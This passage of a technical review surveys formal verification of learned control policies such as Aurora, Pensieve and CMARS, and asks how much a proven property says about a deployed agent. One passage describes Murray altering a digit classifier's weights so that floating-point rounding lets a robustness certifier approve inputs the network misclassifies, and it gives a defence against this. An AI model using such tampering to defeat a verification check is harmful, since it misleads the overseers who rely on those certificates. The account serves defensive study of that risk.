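Docking has only 40 steps, and its equations of motion are linear. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is a non-linear function of position and velocity. But the reachable set that CORA computed also grew out of control while the simulated runs stayed stable, so accumulated error is at least part of the problem. The starting region leaves little room for such error, because at its corner nearest the target the deputy can start at 0.396 metres per second and the speed limit is about 0.403. With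 the range of starting velocities halved, JuliaReach found a proof in 7 seconds. In the certificate proofs, the deputy started at rest and much closer to the target.

A proof for a given number of steps can also depend on how the tool models what happens between them. For a single pendulum, three tools proved the specification for a controller that updates its output at fixed intervals while the pendulum moves continuously. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and it found a violation. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with a simple step-by-step approximation, and the specification fails in their version too.

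The overall results were essentially the same as in 2025, except that JuliaReach ran faster. The networks were still small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

In their survey, Marzari and colleagues similarly call scalability the dominant bottleneck for multi-step verification of reinforcement learning agents. They classify only three of the methods in their table as multi-step. One uses certificates, one monitors the agent while it runs, and one estimates the probability of satisfying a temporal logic formula. They list Marabou as a single-step tool because users have to do the unrolling themselves.

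The survey reports a lack of standard multi-step benchmarks, and the competition only partly makes up for it. Sasaki and colleagues describe only the docking and navigation controllers as trained by reinforcement learning, and many of the others learned by imitating a conventional controller. Every benchmark also comes with explicit equations for how its system moves. None has an environment as unpredictable as the Internet traffic that Aurora faces, so progress in the competition may not carry over to agents like Aurora.

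## How much a proven property says about a deployed agent

An UNSAT result proves that a set of constraints has no solution. The deployed agent can differ from what those constraints describe in its network, environment and arithmetic, and the property may be weaker than its users assume. A faster solver does not fix these problems, all of which can arise even when verifying a single step.

### The verified network is often a stand-in

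Eliyahu and colleagues advise caution about the violations they found, partly because they checked variants of Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM. They retrained Aurora with ReLUs and made the other two deterministic. Aurora networks that earn similar rewards can react differently to packet loss, so proofs and violations found for the retrained network don't necessarily apply to the original.

Several networks are now called "Aurora", so a property proven for one may not hold for another. The one in whiRL reads ten past decisions and has 48 hidden neurons, while the one Zangooei and colleagues checked reads three past decisions and has three layers of 128 neurons. The easiest remedy is to deploy the exact network that was verified. Zangooei and colleagues recommend building agents with ReLUs and compact networks from the start, wherever this does not hurt performance.

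Some engineers approximate the network instead of retraining it. Dethise and colleagues did this for RL-Cache, which decides what a content-delivery server keeps in its cache. Its activation function, ELU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative x into α(eˣ − 1). They replaced this curve with a shifted ReLU, which for α = 1 is max(−1, x). At x = −1 the two differ by 0.37. Dethise and colleagues found the difference generally negligible in the trained network but acknowledge that it weakens the guarantee. Enclosing the curve between straight lines, as verifiers for LSTMs do, would keep the proof valid but loosen the bounds.

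Some systems contain hand-written rules that override the network, and whiRL's case studies left these out. The solver may therefore find a violation that a rule would prevent in the deployed system. A proven property can also fail there if a rule replaces a good action with a bad one. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest adding such rules to the transition relation, so that the query covers the whole controller.

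### Conditions the model leaves out

Even a congestion controller trained on live traffic meets new conditions when routes change or other senders appear. Aurora's proofs generally still apply, because the transition relation allows any traffic response consistent with the sliding window. The docking proofs depend more on the accuracy of their model, since they assume that the spacecraft follows its equations of motion exactly.

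The permitted input ranges can also be too narrow. Dethise and colleagues' tool can take these ranges from a training dataset, using the lowest and highest value of each input as its limits. They describe such limits as impossible to violate. That is true of a physical limit, such as the capacity of a video buffer, but a deployed agent could face a longer delay than any in the data. A proof limited to the ranges in the data doesn't cover such unfamiliar conditions, although covering them is a reason to use verification.

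Marzari and colleagues consider it an open question whether a guarantee should apply to the policy alone, the policy in one environment, or the policy in a set of possible environments.

### Comparing two decisions of one policy

A whiRL user has to specify which action is wrong in a given situation. In most situations nobody knows the best action in advance, which is one reason to use reinforcement learning. diffRL, a tool by Zangooei and colleagues, avoids this problem by comparing two decisions of the same policy.

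It joins two copies of the network. The first copy receives an input x from anywhere in the chosen ranges, and the second receives x + s, where s is a small change. Unlike the copies in an unrolled query, these two do not represent consecutive steps. They show what the policy would do in two slightly different versions of the same moment. The property limits how far the second action may depart from the first:

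- **Robustness:** every input may change by up to ε in either direction, and the action must not change by much.
- **Monotonicity:** only selected inputs change, in one direction, and the action must not move far the wrong way. If the measured throughput rises, for example, Pensieve should not pick a much lower bitrate.

Since x is not fixed, the solver doesn't know which action either copy will choose. diffRL therefore lists every forbidden pair of actions and turns each pair into a separate query. Pensieve has six bitrates, and the tolerance d was three levels. For the throughput property, the forbidden drops are from the highest bitrate to any of the lowest three, from the second highest to either of the lowest two, and from the third highest to the lowest. That makes six queries. Robustness also forbids the six opposite jumps, so it needs 12. The property holds if all the queries are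 UNSAT and fails if any is SAT, so the split loses nothing. (The paper defines a violation as a change of more than d levels, but its query counts fit changes of d or more.)

The tolerance is generous. A Pensieve that dropped from 2,850 to 1,200 kilobits per second because the connection had improved would pass.

### What diffRL found

Zangooei and colleagues set ε to 0.01 and allowed ten minutes per query. They checked two sizes of Pensieve, with about 103,000 and 27,000 parameters, at several points in training. The solver answered most queries when each input could vary over the middle 60% or 80% of its range, but left many unanswered over the full range, especially for robustness. In the larger network, violations of the throughput property became rarer as training went on, but a few remained at the end, and some queries that had been UNSAT later became SAT. The smaller network earned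 almost the same reward as the larger one, and the solver left about 45% fewer of its queries unanswered.

CMARS, the second agent, divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. It has 19 inputs, two or three layers of 32 neurons, and 15 or 30 possible allocations. It should not take more capacity when other groups need more, or cut a group's capacity when that group's signal gets worse. Here the tolerance was about half the number of allocations, which gave 28 or 105 queries per monotonicity property and twice as many for robustness.

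In the most striking counterexample, a change of 0.001 in the inputs moves the allocation in a lightly loaded network from 3 units to 29. The policy may rate these two allocations almost equally, so that a tiny change reverses their order. A near-tie doesn't explain a second case, in which the allocation falls from 9 units to 1, because the policy's score for 9 units drops from 0.705 to −0.018. With 15 allocations, the three-layer neural network had considerably more violations than the two-layer one.

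The solvers succeeded on different queries:

| Agent | Gurobi | Marabou | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | some unanswered | cannot handle the network's split input | some unanswered |
| CMARS, two layers | all answered | some unanswered | some unanswered |
| CMARS, three layers, 30 allocations | some unanswered | some unanswered | all answered |
| Aurora, middle 70% of each range | all three properties proved | all three proved | all three proved |
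| Aurora, full ranges | all three violated | no answer | no answer |

Of the queries that got an answer for the larger Pensieve, about 60% could be settled by only one of the two usable solvers, so running several solvers side by side is worthwhile.

The Aurora proofs cover 70% of each input's range, but the network has nine inputs, so they cover only about 4% of the space of possible inputs (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). If Zangooei and colleagues trimmed both ends of each range, as they did for Pensieve, the proofs also leave out the extremes, including latency ratios close to 1, the lowest possible value. All four of Eliyahu and colleagues' Aurora properties concern ratios of at most 1.01.

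The Aurora properties are also narrow. They rule out only cases where a small change in the inputs moves the output from 0.25 or more to −0.25 or less, or the reverse in the case of robustness, so they allow a fall from 0.2 to −3.

Zangooei and colleagues point out that a policy that ignores its inputs satisfies every property of this kind. A version of Aurora that lowered its rate at every step would satisfy all three but be useless on an idle link. They suggest applying the properties only to agents that already perform well. Instead of checking monotonicity, designers can build the network so that it cannot violate the property.

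### Did earlier work check only fixed points?

Earlier tools such as whiRL could check properties over ranges of inputs. Zangooei and colleagues write that these tools could only check properties at fixed inputs with a fixed reference action, but they are wrong about the inputs. In the next-step decrease property for Aurora, all 30 inputs can vary independently, and each sending ratio can take any value from 2 up. Amir and colleagues' DeepRM proof also lets the cluster's load vary.

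Dethise and colleagues measured how far the inputs to Pensieve, a video-streaming agent, must change before it picks another bitrate. In an invented situation with steady throughput, the inputs had to change by 8.1% of their ranges. In a recorded situation where Pensieve's output did not clearly favor one bitrate, 4.2% was enough. When only the buffer reading could change, the figures rose to 33.5% and 14%, respectively.

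But Dethise and colleagues also proved a property that covers far more than a fixed point. They say in their introduction that no input makes 1,200 kilobits per second Pensieve's most probable choice. The proof they describe in detail is narrower, because it requires the last four throughput measurements to equal 1,200, but it leaves the other 21 inputs unbounded.

Earlier properties name the unwanted action in advance, such as "hold or raise the rate", so they only suit situations where an expert knows what is wrong. diffRL doesn't require the unwanted action to be named, so it covers situations where nobody knows. However, it checks single decisions and can't detect a policy that is consistently wrong. For example, whiRL can express the fault in which Aurora keeps slowing down on an idle link, but diffRL's robustness and monotonicity properties cannot.

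### Policies that choose at random

A proof about an agent's most likely action doesn't show how often the agent does something else. Dethise and colleagues note that Pensieve sometimes requests 1,200 kilobits per second, because it picks bitrates at random according to the probabilities it assigns them. A policy that picks a bad bitrate with a probability of 1% per chunk will do so at least once in 38% of 48-chunk videos.

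Eliyahu and colleagues list Aurora among the deterministic systems, whereas Zangooei and colleagues describe it as drawing each action from a bell curve around the network's output, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference matters because the proof that Aurora never makes five wrong decisions in a row under heavy loss guarantees only that at least one of the five network outputs is negative. If that output is −0.001, an action drawn from the bell curve is still positive about half the time.

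Zangooei and colleagues expect most agents in this field to run deterministically once deployed, which avoids the problem. A verifier for stochastic agents would have to reason about probabilities, which both research groups leave to future work.

### Rounding

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Dethise and colleagues ran their solver with a precision of 10⁻⁸ and considered the error negligible. It usually is for a single decision, but it can grow over several steps. If a policy magnifies every error fivefold at each step, an error of 10⁻⁸ becomes about 0.1 after ten steps.

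Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters for image classifiers. The certifier in these tests bounds how fast a network's outputs can change. It calculates exactly, so only the network rounds. On three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for image changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the sizes people normally test, between 0.141 and 0.3, found none.

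Murray then tampered with the digit classifier's weights so that the network adds a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000.02 rounds to 1,000,000 and a signal of 0.02 is lost. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classifies differently. Using the same change, Murray refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates for the other two classifiers.

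Rounding is therefore a minor risk for someone who trained the network but a serious one for someone who received the weights from a stranger. To address it, Murray bounds how far rounding can move the outputs and requires the winning class to lead by more than that. This check takes milliseconds per input, but it covers only single classifications, not runs of a policy.

A simpler precaution for policies is to prove slightly more than necessary. For example, one can prove that Aurora's output under heavy loss is below −0.001 rather than just below 0. The TurtleBot queries had a margin in the opposite direction, since they ignored violations in which the wrong action won by only a little.

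Monotonicity needs particular care because rounding can break it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. The paper studies tools that check the network's program code, which would remove the mismatch between the arithmetic in the proof and the arithmetic the network runs on. Earlier attempts to use such tools on neural networks had mixed results.

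### Checking the solver's work

Solvers can also contain errors. Zangooei and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN resolved every query about the CMARS network with three layers and 30 allocations, and that it found fewer violations than Marabou. If both statements refer to that network, the solvers returned opposite results for at least one query, but the second statement may refer to other CMARS networks. Running Marabou's counterexamples through the network would show whether the violations it found are real.

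That check works for any SAT answer, but an UNSAT answer comes with no input to run. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes what a solver can supply instead: a tree of cases, with a list of weights for each final case that combines its inequalities into an obvious contradiction. The small network from the beginning, y = h₁ + 2h₂, shows how this works. For inputs between −5 and 5, the claim is that y never reaches 20. The proof has two cases:

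- If x ≥ 0, then y = x. Adding y ≥ 20 and x ≤ 5 gives 20 ≤ 5.
- If x ≤ 0, then y = −2x. Adding y ≥ 20 and twice x ≥ −5 gives 20 ≤ 10.

A checking program only has to repeat the additions and confirm that the cases cover everything, so it can be far simpler than the solver. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying the solver directly as close to infeasible.

The proof tree grows with every case split, and according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), its size can be exponential in the number of neurons. Unrolling the network over more steps multiplies that number. The proof checker must also be trustworthy, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic. Researchers have since written a separate checker in Imandra, a language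 designed for such proofs.

The conflict over the Aurora query is more likely to come from whether its constraints describe eventual increase or eventual change than from an error in the solver's reasoning. A certificate would check only whether the solver reasoned correctly from the constraints it was given.

### What this offers for the safety of learned agents

These proofs are worth doing because they have found faults in controllers that had trained well, such as the TurtleBot's collisions and the CMARS policy's jumps. Testing might have found these faults too, but it could not have shown that a fault was absent. Exact methods can also describe behaviour completely within a chosen region of inputs. Dethise and colleagues mapped the bitrate Pensieve chooses for every combination of throughput and buffer level, with the other inputs fixed. An operator can see from these maps that Pensieve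 always picks the lowest bitrate when the buffer holds six seconds of video and throughput is below 1,250 kilobits per second.

The case against these methods as a general route to safety is that somebody must write the property as linear conditions on meaningful inputs. Dethise and colleagues consider this need for meaningful inputs inherent in the task. RL-Cache transforms object sizes and access times before its network reads them, but they could still write properties for it because conditions on the original quantities translate into conditions on the transformed ones. An agent that reads camera images or text has no such quantities to start from, so nobody can express a property like "gives harmful advice" as inequalities on the words of a conversation.

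The method also works partly because the networks are small and the agents have few actions to choose from. The number of diffRL queries grows roughly with the square of the number of actions. Pensieve needed six or 12 queries, but an agent choosing among 50,000 words would have about 2.5 billion ordered pairs of words.

Most language-model agents are built on transformers, which Marzari and colleagues list in their survey as an open challenge for verifying reinforcement learning policies. A transformer's attention mechanism is not piecewise linear, and its input is a history of varying length, which existing methods struggle to describe. The survey's table includes only one method for transformers, a single-step method that they class as not ready for reinforcement learning.

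Two results mentioned earlier come closest to a multi-step proof about a language-model agent. Xie and Alanwar's certificates cover texts of unlimited length, but the models they certify classify film reviews and take no actions. Corsi and colleagues' robots take instructions from a large model, but the analysis covers only the small network that makes the final choice.

The film-review certificate and the robot analysis both avoid defining good behaviour in terms of text. The certificate requires only that synonyms leave the answer unchanged, much as diffRL compares two decisions without checking which is right. This approach could apply to many language tasks, but a model that gives the same harmful answer to every paraphrase of a question would also pass. The robot analysis sets conditions on distance-sensor readings, where "too close" is a number. It rules out specific physical harms,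 provided that every dangerous action has to pass through the small network.
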